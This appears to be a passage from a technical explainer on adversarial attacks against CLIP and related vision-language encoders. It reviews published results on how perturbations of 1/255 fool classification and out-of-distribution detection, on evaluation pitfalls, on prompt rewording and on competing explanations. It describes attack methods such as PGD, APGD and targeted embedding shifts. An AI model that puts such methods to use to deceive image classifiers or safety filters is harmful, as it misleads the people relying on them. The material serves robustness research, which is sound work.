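The attacker doesn't have to change every colour value. Suppose that moving all 150,528 values by a fifth of a step is just enough to change the class. The attacker could instead pick the fifth of the values where the loss has the steepest slopes, about 30,000 of them, and move each by a full step. This changes the loss at least as much, as long as the slopes stay constant.

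Attacks with other step sizes, such as APGD, can end on fractional values. The attacker then has to round the finished image and check that CLIP still misclassifies it.

### Recognizing unfamiliar images

Small perturbations also make CLIP fail at out-of-distribution detection, which means determining whether an image belongs to any of a known set of classes. A system might use this detection to pass unfamiliar images to a person instead of guessing their class.

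Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested it with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. The task is hard because both contain small photos of a similar style and differ only in their classes. CLIP gets the class names of both sets, and each image x receives the score

score(x) = highest similarity with a familiar class − highest similarity with an unfamiliar class

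A high score means the image looks familiar. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Perfect detection gives 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

CLIP's AUROC was 94.68% on unmodified images. Fort then used the gradient of the score to alter 128 unfamiliar images so that they would look familiar to CLIP. Changes of at most 1/255 reduced the AUROC to below 10%, which means that in more than nine out of ten comparisons, the altered unfamiliar image looked more familiar to CLIP than a familiar one.

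Fort ran the same test on detectors that use an ordinary vision transformer, ViT-L/16, with further training on the labels of CIFAR-100:

| Detector | AUROC, unmodified | AUROC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with class names | 94.68% | below 10% |
| ViT-L/16, highest class probability | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| ViT-L/16, Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| ViT-L/16, relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11% | 71.84% |

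The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's embedding lies from the nearest class, adjusted for how widely each class's embeddings spread. The relative version subtracts the distance to the familiar images as a whole. CLIP was the least robust of the detectors, which agrees with the RoZ results. The sample of 128 images is small, but a fall of more than 84 points is far too large to be chance.

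### Why published figures differ

The two studies of B/32 disagree slightly at 1/255. Xing and colleagues report an average accuracy of 2.7%, and Schlarmann and colleagues report 0.3%. The choice of test sets doesn't explain the difference, because the average from Xing and colleagues is 2.9% on the 11 sets that both studies used. Schlarmann and colleagues used a stronger attack, which probably accounts for most of the difference, although the studies also used different prompts and image sizes.

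Other studies show much larger gaps in accuracy, and one-step attacks cause some of the largest. In the RoZ results for CIFAR-10, the version of CLIP with the largest ResNet (ResNet50x16) kept 62.8% accuracy under one FGSM step of 8/255, but 0% under 12 steps of BIM with the same budget.

The single FGSM step of 8/255 fails because it overshoots. The median size of the smallest successful step on this model was about 0.001, roughly a thirtieth of that. Half of the images are therefore misclassified after some very short step, yet well over half survive the long one, so at least an eighth must be fooled by a short step but not by the long one.

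A one-step test can make undefended CLIP look better than models trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best of Schlarmann and colleagues' defended encoders scores 37.1% at 4/255, well below the undefended model's 62.8% in the one-step test, which allowed twice the budget. A fair comparison would use the same strong attack on both models. The defended encoder scored 37.1% against two 100-step APGD runs, whereas 12 BIM steps are enough to reduce the undefended model's accuracy to zero.

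This also matters when researchers use CLIP to test other models. *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests classifiers on altered images. To check that each altered image still shows its original class, CLIP and two other models vote on the class. Zhang and colleagues use three models so that the test depends less on the robustness of any one.

An attack with a smaller budget can need more steps. At 2/255, Schlarmann and colleagues' attack made LLaVA output the chosen sentence in 59.3% of attempts with 500 steps and in all attempts with 10,000. At 4/255, 500 steps were enough every time. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* uses a light setting with 2 steps at 1/255 and a stronger one with 10 steps at 2/255, so a difference in results between them reflects both the budget and the number of steps.

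Repeating the steps doesn't guarantee a strong attack. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues also tested an ordinary ViT-B/16 with a linear classifier on top. It kept 91.3% accuracy under FGSM and 91.1% under BIM at 8/255, which would make it far more robust than CLIP. But DeepFool reduced the same model's accuracy to 0% with a median perturbation of only 0.0026, so FGSM and BIM had failed, possibly because of vanishing gradients. Near-identical accuracy under one-step and many-step attacks is a warning sign, because extra steps should normally help the attacker.

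The choice of attack loss makes a smaller difference for CLIP. At 1/255, Xing and colleagues found an average accuracy of 2.7% with cross-entropy and 3.5% with the CW loss. On Stanford Cars, a set of car models, accuracy was 0.02% with cross-entropy and 2.4% with CW, but on DTD, a set of textures, CW was the slightly stronger attack. Combining attacks, as AutoAttack does, avoids guessing which loss will work best.

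Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic can hide very small perturbations. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart, or an eighth of 1/255. A program that stores colour values this way can't accurately represent a change of 0.0008 in the brighter half of the range. Rounding affects whole steps of 1/255 much less.

But higher precision can't make up for a weak attack. Schlarmann and colleagues compared two attacks on captions from the chatbot OpenFlamingo, using 200 images and a budget of 2/255. An older attack that ran entirely in 32-bit arithmetic lowered the caption score from about 80 to 5.7. Their own sequence of 16-bit and 32-bit attacks lowered it to 1.3. The older attack took about five hours on average and the newer one 40 minutes.

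The choice of prompts affects accuracy before the attack. On unmodified ImageNet photos, B/32 reaches 59.7% in the study by Xing and colleagues, who use one prompt per class. It reaches 62.2% with the averaged prompts of Schlarmann and colleagues, and 63.4% in the RoZ benchmark, which averages 80 prompts. A strong attack reduces accuracy to nearly zero in each study, so the reported loss can differ by several points even when the attacks work equally well.

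CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, and CLIP enlarges them to 224 by 224. An attacker who alters the enlarged image can change 150,528 colour values, while one who has to alter the original can change only 3,072, each of which affects a whole patch of the enlarged image.

Fort measured this effect on the ViT-L/16 detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance and enlarges images to 384 by 384 pixels. A 1/255 attack lowered the AUROC from 98.0% to 41.3% when applied to the enlarged images, but only to 93.1% when applied to the original small images. Studies that attack enlarged images can therefore report much lower robustness than studies that attack the original files, even at the same stated budget.

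A smaller image no longer helps CLIP once the perturbation reaches 2/255. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images at their original size, and at 2/255 the accuracy of L/14 fell from 95.2% to zero.

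## Does an attack depend on how the classes are worded?

An attacker who uses class prompts alters the image to work against particular wordings, such as "a photo of a cat", but whoever runs CLIP may use others, such as "an image of a cat" or "a kitty". New wording changes the text embeddings that CLIP compares with the image embedding, which stays the same. The attack still works only if the altered image's embedding is closer to a wrong class's new text embedding than to the correct class's.

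An attack is more likely to still work when the classes are reworded if it goes well past the first wrong answer. In the dog photo, "dog" leads "cat" by 0.04. Suppose "hound" also leads "kitty" by 0.04, and the attack shifts this second difference three quarters as much as the first. If the attack stops as soon as "cat" overtakes "dog", it has shifted the first difference by slightly more than 0.04 and the second by about 0.03, so "hound" still leads by about 0.01. If it continues until "cat" leads by 0.04, it has shifted the first difference by 0.08 and the second by 0.06, so "kitty" now leads by 0.02.

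Whether an attack still works after the classes are reworded also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack works if CLIP assigns the image any wrong class, even a different one than before, but a targeted attack works only if CLIP still matches the image to the concept the attacker chose.

### From "frog" to "toad"

In the 2021 blog post, Fort tested targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 images. Fort altered an image using one list of class names, then classified it again using a second list that meant the same to a person, with "kitty" for "cat" and "hound" for "dog". When Fort altered an airplane image so that CLIP would classify it as "frog", CLIP classified it as "toad" with the second list.

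A third list replaced the class names with vague descriptions. Fort altered another airplane photo to make CLIP classify it as "deer". CLIP matched the original photo to "vehicle that flies in the air" and the altered one to "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". Such descriptions worked "to a much lower extent" than synonyms. Fort concluded that CLIP associates the altered image with the broad concept, and that the attack doesn't just exploit a quirk of one label.

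These are mostly single cases, and the post gives no success rates for either list. The test was also fairly easy because the ten classes were very different, so "toad" only had to score higher than names for things like trucks and ships. A list with "toad", "newt" and "lizard" would have shown more precisely where the attack had moved the embedding.

Stronger evidence comes from ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two models built on CLIP that also handle sound. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) paired 100 ImageNet photos with random target classes and used PGD to raise the cosine similarity between each photo and its target prompt. With a perturbation limit of 1/255, ImageBind assigned the target class to 93% of the photos and AudioCLIP to 90%. For ImageBind, the average cosine with the target prompt rose from 0.09 to 0.57, about twice the 0.29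 between unmodified photos and their correct prompts.

The team then checked whether the embedding had changed in ways that the class prompts don't measure. They passed ImageBind's embeddings to an image generator and had a separate classifier label the pictures it produced. For photos altered by up to 16/255, the classifier gave 64% of the generated pictures the target label and none the original label. It still gave 77% of the altered photos their original label. The generator receives only the embedding, not a list of classes, so the attack must have moved the embedding to a region that represents the target concept more generally.

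An attack can fool the classifier without moving the image's embedding that close to the target prompt. Zhang, Jha and colleagues also ran a gradient-free version of the attack and stopped it once the predicted class changed. The average cosine with the target prompt was then 0.26, and almost none of the generated pictures showed the target. When they let the attack run longer, the cosine reached 0.37 and 38% of the pictures showed the target. The gradient attack at 1/255 reaches 0.57, which suggests that even this budget can change more than the label, although the team reports no generated pictures for it.

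### Rephrasing the template

*One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) measured how well untargeted attacks carry over from one prompt to another. It computed attacks with six prompts and classified each set of attacked images with all six, averaging over 11 test sets. Each attack used 100 steps of PGD. The image encoder was an adversarially fine-tuned ViT-B/32, so it kept about 10% accuracy where the original CLIP would have kept almost none. The accuracies match the paper's other results for this encoder at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

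The table shows accuracy under attack, in percent, for four of the prompts. The last prompt is a string of random letters followed by the class name.

| Prompt used to classify | Attack used the class name alone | Attack used "a photo of a" | Attack used "an image of a" | Attack used random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 9.97 | 10.47 | 10.53 | 12.18 |
| "a photo of a" + class | 11.32 | 10.40 | 10.59 | 13.61 |
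| "an image of a" + class | 11.16 | 10.47 | 10.42 | 13.40 |
| Random letters + class | 9.52 | 9.72 | 9.73 | 8.53 |

The attack was nearly always strongest when it used the same prompt as the classifier, but switching from one natural wording to another raised the classifier's accuracy by less than a percentage point. This encoder classifies about 33% of unmodified images correctly with hand-written prompts, and the attack lowers that by more than 21 points whichever natural wording the attacker picks. An attack computed with random letters was up to 3.3 points weaker but still caused most of the drop in accuracy. These results support the conclusion that the attacker needs the class names and a sensible sentence around them, which is weaker than Li and colleagues' conclusion that access to the classifier's prompts is vital for a strong attack.

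The original CLIP's embeddings move further under the same perturbation budget, so attacks on it should go further past the decision boundary and work at least as well when the classes are reworded, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### Describing the classes more richly

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, argue that attacks computed with one hand-written template often overfit to its phrasing. Their example is an attack that uses "a photo of a" and fails against "an image of a". In Li and colleagues' experiment, however, the same change raised accuracy by only 0.05 points.

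Their own test uses longer descriptions. They took images from six animal classes in ImageNet and used PGD to lower each image's cosine with the template prompt for its true class. They then compared the original and altered images using three similarity scores:

- The ordinary CLIP score, which is the cosine with the template prompt.
- CuPL, which compares the image with descriptions written by a language model, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill".
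- WCA, which cuts the image into smaller crops and compares those with the same kind of description.

The template score fell for 100% of the altered images, as intended. If the attack had no systematic effect on a score, that score would fall for about half of the images. The CuPL score fell for 64.8%, only somewhat more than half. The WCA score fell for just 28.6%, so by that measure most of the altered images matched their true class better than before.

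The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the embedding of a single prompt. The image embedding has 512 entries, so it can move away from that prompt in many directions, some of which barely affect its similarity to a longer description of the same animal. The attack also doesn't use the prompts for other classes, so it doesn't push the embedding toward another animal.

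Zhang, Huang and colleagues say that these images may fail to fool CLIP under the richer scores, and that some make it more confident in the right answer. The test doesn't establish either claim, because it measures similarity with the true class only. If a dog photo's cosine similarity rises from 0.27 to 0.29 with a description of dogs, but from 0.23 to 0.31 with a description of cats, CLIP's answer changes from dog to cat even though the photo now matches the true class better. Showing that an attack fails requires scores for every class and the resulting accuracy.

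The low WCA figure may also have little to do with wording. WCA gives the encoder crops of the image, but the attacker computed the perturbation for the whole image. A fair test of wording would change only the text, as CuPL does.

An attacker who doesn't know how the classes are described can perturb an image against several descriptions at once. Zhang, Huang and colleagues built an attack that lowers the image's average cosine similarity with five descriptions of its true class. They use the resulting images to train a more robust encoder.

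### Averaging many prompts

Evaluations that average several prompts per class already combine different wordings, such as "A photo of a large {label}" and "A photo of a little {label}" in the RoZ benchmark. If t₁ to tₙ are the length-one embeddings of the prompts for one class and m is their average, the image's cosine with the averaged prompt is

cos(φ(x), m) = (1/‖m‖) · (1/n) Σᵢ cos(φ(x), tᵢ)

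If a class is represented by the average of its normalized template embeddings, the image's cosine with that average is the mean of its cosines with the separate templates, multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on the image. An attacker who knows the templates can compute the gradient of this cosine as easily as for a single prompt. Lowering this cosine lowers the mean cosine with the templates, so the attack depends less on any one phrasing.

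There is no sign that averaging prompts protects CLIP. The RoZ benchmark and Schlarmann and colleagues both used averaged prompts, and perturbations of 1/255 or less still fooled B/32 on most images.

### Learning the prompts

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an automated search could find more robust prompts than people write. Their method, CLIP-Auto, starts with the four words "A photo of a" in front of the class name. At each step it uses gradients to estimate which replacement words would most reduce the classification loss on ImageNet's training images. It tries the 20 best candidates for each position and keeps the most promising combinations. One search produced "lovely picture show the". CLIP-Auto then averages 186 such prompts for B/32 and 8 for ResNet101.

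The learned prompts raised B/32's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 63.4% to 65.2% but hardly changed its robustness. The median DeepFool perturbation rose from 0.0008 to 0.0009 of the pixel range. This median changed by at most 0.0001, about a fortieth of 1/255, on all six encoders in the study. Under the 12-step BIM attack at 8/255, accuracy was 0% with both kinds of prompt on every encoder. Against attacks that can only query the model, the learned prompts did a few points better on some encoders and worse on others.

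Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because the image representation largely determines the result and the prompts have limited influence. The distances involved support this explanation. Better prompts shift the boundaries between classes, but the margins are only a few hundredths in cosine similarity. In the ImageBind experiment, a perturbation of 1/255 raised the cosine similarity with a chosen prompt by 0.48, far more than a slight shift in a boundary could offset.

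CLIP-Auto learned its prompts from unmodified images, so they weren't trained for robustness. Li and colleagues trained prompts on attacked images, putting one learned vector, which need not correspond to a real word, in front of the class name. Compared with hand-written prompts, this raised their fine-tuned encoder's robust accuracy at 4/255 by an average of 8.5 points, and its clean accuracy by 13 points. The attacks in this test used the learned prompts, so the gain doesn't come from hiding the wording from the attacker. However, training the prompts requires labelled images from the task, which zero-shot classification is supposed to make unnecessary.

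Adding real words to the prompt can also help. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-free and Accessible Prompt Learning to Enhance Adversarial Robustness*, searched CLIP's vocabulary for tokens to add. Robust accuracy rose from 31.9% to 36.8–38.3% at 1/255, depending on the number of training images, and from 10.1% to 12.6–14.2% at 4/255. The starting figures are far above those of the original CLIP and close to those of the encoder that Li and colleagues used, so this gain probably also depends on earlier adversarial fine-tuning.

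*Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) likewise reports better resistance to white-box and black-box attacks after fitting prompts to the embeddings of attacked images. But when Li and colleagues tried their method on CLIP with its standard weights, it couldn't effectively raise the model's robustness. They attribute this to how little a prompt can adjust compared with the encoders, whose weights stay fixed.

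## Why does so small a change move the embedding so far?

Rewording the prompts, or even learning new ones, leaves undefended CLIP almost as easy to fool. Most of the cause must therefore lie in how the image encoder turns pixels into an embedding. Part of the cause is common to all neural networks that classify images, because an image has so many colour values that tiny effects add up. But fooling an ordinary classifier with the same network design typically takes a perturbation four to ten times as large as fooling CLIP does. To explain the difference, researchers have looked at CLIP's contrastive training, the closeness of its prompt embeddings and the modality gap.

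### Many tiny changes add up

Write m for the lead of "dog" over "cat", which is the difference between their cosines, and gᵢ for the slope of m with respect to colour value i. If the attacker changes each colour value by a small amount δᵢ, the new lead is approximately

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

No δᵢ may be larger than the budget ε. The lead falls most when every colour value moves by the full ε against its slope, which lowers it by ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values (the ℓ1 norm of the gradient). The smallest budget that closes the lead is therefore about

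ε ≈ m(x) / Σᵢ |gᵢ|

The dog photo has a lead of 0.04. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, changing each one by 1/255 closes that lead if the slopes add up to 0.04 × 255, or 10.2. Spread over 150,528 colour values, the average slope is only 0.00007, which is how much the lead would change if one value moved across its full range at that slope.

CLIP's slopes are probably steeper than this. Wang and colleagues found a median perturbation of about 0.2/255 for ViT-B/32. If the dog photo were typical, its slopes would add up to about 50.

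The same calculation shows why random noise is harmless. If every slope were 0.00007 in size, random noise of up to 1/255 would typically change the lead by about 0.00006. An attacker who picks the direction of every change can shift the lead by 0.04, almost 700 times as much.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that even a simple linear model is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations if its input has enough dimensions. If the average slope stays constant, the total effect of a small change to every input grows in proportion to the number of inputs. They proposed this explanation when others were blaming the complicated, non-linear behaviour of neural networks.

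*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many standard network designs, before training, the sum of the slopes grows more slowly, with the square root of the number of inputs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many colour values as one of 32 by 32, so the sum is 7 times as large. The paper also finds that average gradient size closely tracks how vulnerable a network is. Fort's results are consistent with this, since attacks on small CIFAR images did much less damage than attacks on the enlarged versions.

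The calculation assumes that the slopes stay constant, which is only reasonable for small steps. A single step of 8/255 often overshoots on CLIP, while 12 smaller steps succeed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) raises this as an objection to the linear explanation, because taking many steps would gain the attacker little if networks were nearly linear.

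*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) also disputes that linearity is a sufficient explanation. As Salvatore and colleagues summarize it, the boundary between two classes tilts so that it passes close to real images along directions in which real images hardly vary. Training images provide little information about how a network should respond in those directions. There are many such directions. By one measure that Salvatore and colleagues use, photos of a single kind of scene vary in only about 20 of the 150,528 possible dimensions.

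A network with many inputs isn't necessarily fragile. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned B/32 on attacked images, which raised its ImageNet accuracy under attack at 2/255 from zero to 29.6%, even though it still took the same 150,528 colour values as input.

Given the formula for ε, an explanation specific to CLIP has to show that CLIP's leads are small compared with its slopes. A small lead alone isn't enough, because halving every score halves both the lead and the slopes and leaves ε unchanged. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the same comparison for linear classifiers, where a small perturbation can change the predicted class if the score is small compared with the weights. It adds that the altered image must not cross the true boundary, since otherwise its class really has changed.

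### Contrastive training separates images of the same class

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, studied networks that learn from images without labels or captions. One common method, SimCLR, makes two randomly altered versions of each image, for example with different colours. It trains the network to give these two versions similar embeddings and to push the embeddings of all other images away. Because the method uses no labels, it also pushes apart the embeddings of two different dog photos.

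Gupta and colleagues argue that pushing all images apart, regardless of class, spreads them evenly over the embedding space. Each class then covers a wide area, and many images lie near a boundary between classes. If the method uses labels and only pushes apart images of different classes, each class can shrink into a tight cluster with more room around it.

One experiment compared ResNet50s trained on CIFAR-10 with and without labels, using otherwise similar training. With labels, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class. Without labels, it was 1.19 times. AutoAttack at 1/255 reduced accuracy from 95.5% to 24.3% for the model trained with labels, and from 92.7% to 13.7% for the one trained without them.

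They then changed the label-free method so that it stopped pushing apart images with already very similar embeddings, which probably belong to the same class. This raised accuracy under the same attack from 13.7% to 19.3%, about halfway to the result with labels. It is their best evidence that separating same-class images causes some of the fragility, because the rest of the training method stayed the same.

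The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of published models on ImageNet under 40 steps of PGD. BYOL and DINO also learn without labels, but they don't push the embeddings of different images apart.

| Network and training | Clean | 0.25/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, labels | 76.7 | 28.2 | 0.7 |
| ResNet50, contrastive (SimCLR) | 69.0 | 10.9 | 0.2 |
| ResNet50, BYOL | 74.6 | 32.6 | 1.9 |
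| ViT-B/16, labels | 81.1 | 59.6 | 27.5 |
| ViT-B/16, contrastive (MoCo v3) | 76.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 78.0 | 58.0 | 14.1 |

The contrastive models are the least robust in each group, as the explanation predicts. However, the ResNet50 trained with labels also loses nearly all its accuracy at 1/255. Separating same-class images can help explain why some models fail at smaller budgets than others, but a model can fail at 1/255 without being trained to do this. DINO doesn't push images apart, yet it is much weaker at 1/255 than the transformer trained with labels, so other differences in training must matter too.

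Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, reached a similar result on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Contrastive training without labels gave the least robust networks, and adding a loss that uses labels made them more robust. But they also found that clean and attacked images produced clearly different internal activations in every normally trained network, whether or not it was trained with labels.

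It is uncertain how much of this applies to CLIP, whose loss compares images only with captions, not with each other. If two dog photos have the same caption, both move toward the same text embedding and therefore toward each other, so the caption works like a loose label. But the loss also counts each photo's caption as a wrong answer for the other photo. If 1% of the images in a batch of 32,768 showed dogs, every dog photo would have more than 300 captions of other dogs counted against it. Detailed captions would separate the photos further, because the loss rewards CLIP for telling one dog from another.

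CLIP probably falls between the label-free and the labelled methods. If the explanation applies to it, CLIP should be less robust than an ordinary classifier with the same design, which is what Wang and colleagues found. But their ordinary classifiers also learned from different images and used no prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. A better test would be to train CLIP without treating captions from an image's own class as wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues made the equivalent change in image-only training.

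### Prompt embeddings lie close together

The text encoder gives different class prompts quite similar embeddings. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, measured the average cosine between prompts for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100:

| CLIP version | Average cosine between prompts |
|---|---|
| ResNet50x4 | 0.70 |
| ResNet50x16 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.78 |
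| ViT-B/16 | 0.76 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.75 |

The text embeddings of the class prompts have high cosine similarities with each other. Random sentences from Wikipedia do too, so the choice of classes isn't the reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that closely packed prompts lie nearer to the boundaries between classes, which allows more adversarial images.

As evidence, they trained a new network, a ResNet18, on attacked CIFAR-100 images to bring each image's embedding close to CLIP's prompt embedding for its class. After 200 passes through the data, its accuracy was still far below that of the same network trained with widely spaced target vectors. When they spread CLIP's prompt embeddings out, lowering the average cosine similarity between them for B/32 from 0.78 to 0.20, robust accuracy nearly caught up. They built a defence on this finding.

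The experiment shows that closely packed prompts make poor training targets. It doesn't show that they make the existing CLIP model fragile, and a simple argument suggests they don't. The lead of "dog" over "cat" is the dot product of the image embedding with the difference between the two prompt embeddings. Halving that difference halves the lead, but it also halves the effect of any movement of the image embedding, so the attacker needs the same budget as before.

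Most of the similarity between prompts also has no influence on the predicted class. Subtracting the average prompt embedding from each prompt embedding lowers the average dot product between different prompts from 0.78 to slightly below zero. But it changes every class score for a given image by the same amount, so CLIP still predicts the same class for every image, including attacked ones, and its robust accuracy stays the same.

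The slow training has another likely cause. Li, Zhang and colleagues' first experiment rewarded the network only for a high cosine with the correct prompt. The average cosine between prompts was 0.78, so a network that gave every image the same embedding, in the direction of the average prompt, would have an average cosine of 0.88 with the correct one. Learning to tell the classes apart would then add little to the reward. If the targets were widely spaced, using the same embedding for every image would give an average cosine of about zero.

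Whether an attack on CLIP succeeds depends on how far the attacker can move the image embedding compared with its distance from the boundary between two prompts. For embeddings of length one, that distance is the image's lead (its cosine similarity to the correct prompt minus its similarity to the other) divided by the distance between the two prompt embeddings. If "dog" and "cat" have a cosine similarity of 0.78, their embeddings are 0.66 apart, and a dog photo with a lead of 0.04 is 0.04/0.66, or about 0.06, from the boundary.

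### The modality gap

Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of CLIP's embedding space, a separation known as the modality gap. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the vector between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, and analyses why it forms and how it affects robustness.

Before training, CLIP's random weights place all images in one tight cluster and all texts in another, and the distance between the clusters is much larger than the distances within them. Chowers and colleagues prove that, from this starting point, training first flattens each cluster in the direction of the gap. Eventually all images have nearly the same position along that direction, and all texts have nearly the same position on the other side of the gap.

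The contrastive loss then has almost no effect on the gap. It pulls a text toward its own image with a strength of a − b along the gap, and pushes it away from the images in the batch with weights that depend on how similar they are to the text. If these weights add up to one, the total push is also a − b and cancels the pull. Training still matches images with their texts in all other directions, but the gap stays. The weights don't always add up to one, but in simulations they came close late in training.

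The result is a gap at right angles to the differences between texts. Moving all the text embeddings along such a gap changes their distances to an image in the same way, so the nearest text stays the nearest and clean accuracy doesn't change. This is another of the paper's theorems.

Closing the gap does help against random noise in the text embeddings. Let w be the difference between two prompt embeddings, y the image embedding measured from the midpoint between them, and η the noise in w. CLIP keeps its answer as long as

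(w + η) · y > 0

The gap affects the noise term η · y but not the lead w · y. If the noise in each entry of the prompt embeddings has variance σ², the variance of η · y is 2σ²‖y‖². A smaller gap makes y shorter, which reduces the effect of the noise.

In the dog example, with a cosine of 0.78 between the prompts, the image embedding is about 1.18 from their midpoint. If σ is 0.025, one of the noise levels in the paper, the noise term has a standard deviation of about 0.042, slightly more than the lead of 0.04, so it would change the answer about 17% of the time. If closing the gap halved the distance to the midpoint, that rate would fall to about 3%.

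Experiments on several CLIP-style models support this. Chowers and colleagues added random noise to the text embeddings and found that predictions changed less often as they closed the gap, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Closing the gap also helped when they rounded the embeddings to save storage and when they reworded answers in a visual question-answering test.

None of these experiments includes gradient-based attacks on images, and the theorems give no reason to expect that closing the gap would help against them. If moving the texts along the gap leaves the nearest text unchanged for every image embedding, that includes the embeddings of attacked images, so any perturbation that fooled CLIP before the move still fools it.

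This holds exactly for the main version of the method, which first adjusts the gap vector to be at right angles to the text embeddings. A looser version that moves the text embeddings in other directions can change some predictions, including correct ones. The modality gap therefore explains why CLIP is sensitive to noise in its prompts, but not why changing the pixels by 1/255 moves the image embedding so far. The gap might still have an indirect effect, for instance by changing what the image encoder learns, but the theorems don't cover that.

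### How far the embedding moves

Schlarmann and colleagues took 500 ImageNet photos and used 100 steps of APGD, with a budget of 4/255, to move each photo's ViT-L/14 embedding as far as possible from its original position. The average squared distance was 903.8 for the original CLIP, or a distance of about 30, and 81.9 for their own most robust encoder, or a distance of about 9.

These embeddings aren't scaled to length one, so part of the distance may only be a change in length. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between the image and a prompt can change by at most twice the distance divided by the length of the longer of the original and altered image embeddings. Two cosines can never differ by more than 2, so for a distance of 30 this limit is useful only if that length exceeds 30.

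In Zhang, Jha and colleagues' test of ImageBind, a perturbation of 1/255 raised the average cosine with the target prompt from 0.09 to 0.57. For a photo with those two values, the angle to the prompt falls from 85 to 55 degrees, so the embedding must have turned by at least 30 degrees. A turn that large moves an embedding of length one by at least 0.5, while the dog photo in the example is only 0.06 from the boundary.

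Whether an attack works depends on the direction in which the embedding moves, as well as the distance. Xing and colleagues propose a defence that adds random noise of up to 4/255 to each incoming image and measures how far the embedding moves relative to its length. The embeddings of attacked images move unusually little under small noise, so the defence activates when the movement is below 0.2, a threshold the team chose by looking at clean images. This suggests that random noise moves many clean embeddings by more than a fifth of their length. Yet noise of the same size leaves CLIP's average accuracy unchanged, because it moves embeddings mostly in directions that don't favour a wrong class.

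An attack that uses class prompts chooses the direction in which the embedding moves. *CLIPure* (2025) compares the embeddings of example images with those of many words. The best-matching words have fairly even cosine similarities for clean images, but for attacked images, words for the wrong class have abnormally high ones. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) also describes attacks as breaking the alignment between image and text embeddings.

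Attackers can also choose a direction without any prompt. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) starts with an AI-generated image and searches for a perturbation that moves its embedding along the directions in which CLIP's image embeddings vary most. Changes below 0.05 of the pixel range moved the embedding a long way. That limit is about 13/255, far above the budgets that defeat zero-shot classification, so the result is better evidence about which directions work than about how small a perturbation can be.

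### How much of image space matches a prompt

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation in which so many possible images match any given prompt that one is always close by. They tested this on ViT-B/32 by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the image's cosine with a prompt reached 0.6. This is a high threshold, because a natural photo typically has a cosine of about 0.3 with a prompt such as "an image of a cat", and white noise has about 0.25.

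They repeated this from many random starting points and estimated how many dimensions the resulting images filled. One of their measures is the participation ratio. If λⱼ is the variance of the images along direction j, it is

(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

The ratio is 1 if the images vary in only one direction, and equals the number of dimensions if they vary equally in all of them. For CLIP, it was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural photos of the same scenes. The images with a cosine of 0.6 looked like noise to people.

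Points tend to lie closer to a set that fills more dimensions. In a simplified model of 32 by 32 images, the average squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues also examined 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers of varying robustness. The more robust classifiers had sets with fewer dimensions, and these sets were further from random images.

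However, the sampling method may produce part of this result. Each search starts from independent random noise, which already varies in every dimension. If a small change is enough to reach the prompt, the final images are still mostly noise and will also fill nearly every dimension. A high participation ratio could then result from the network's fragility rather than cause it. Salvatore and colleagues show that robustness and dimension are correlated, but not that lowering the dimension would make a network robust.

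The explanation also isn't specific to CLIP. An ordinary ResNet50 had a ratio above 130,000 on ImageNet, close to CLIP's. The explanation may help show why image classifiers are fragile in general, but not why CLIP fails at smaller budgets.

### Predictive but fragile features

Another explanation is that networks learn patterns that help to predict the class but that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues proposed this in 2019 for image classifiers in general. For example, a faint texture might be more common in cat photos than in dog photos. A network that relies on it will be more accurate on normal images, but an attacker can add the texture to a dog photo without anyone noticing.

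If this is true of CLIP, an attack should move the embedding toward the target concept, not just toward one sentence. The evidence on reworded classes supports this. Fort's altered image still matched a description of a deer, and an image generator that received only ImageBind's altered embeddings often produced an image of the target object.

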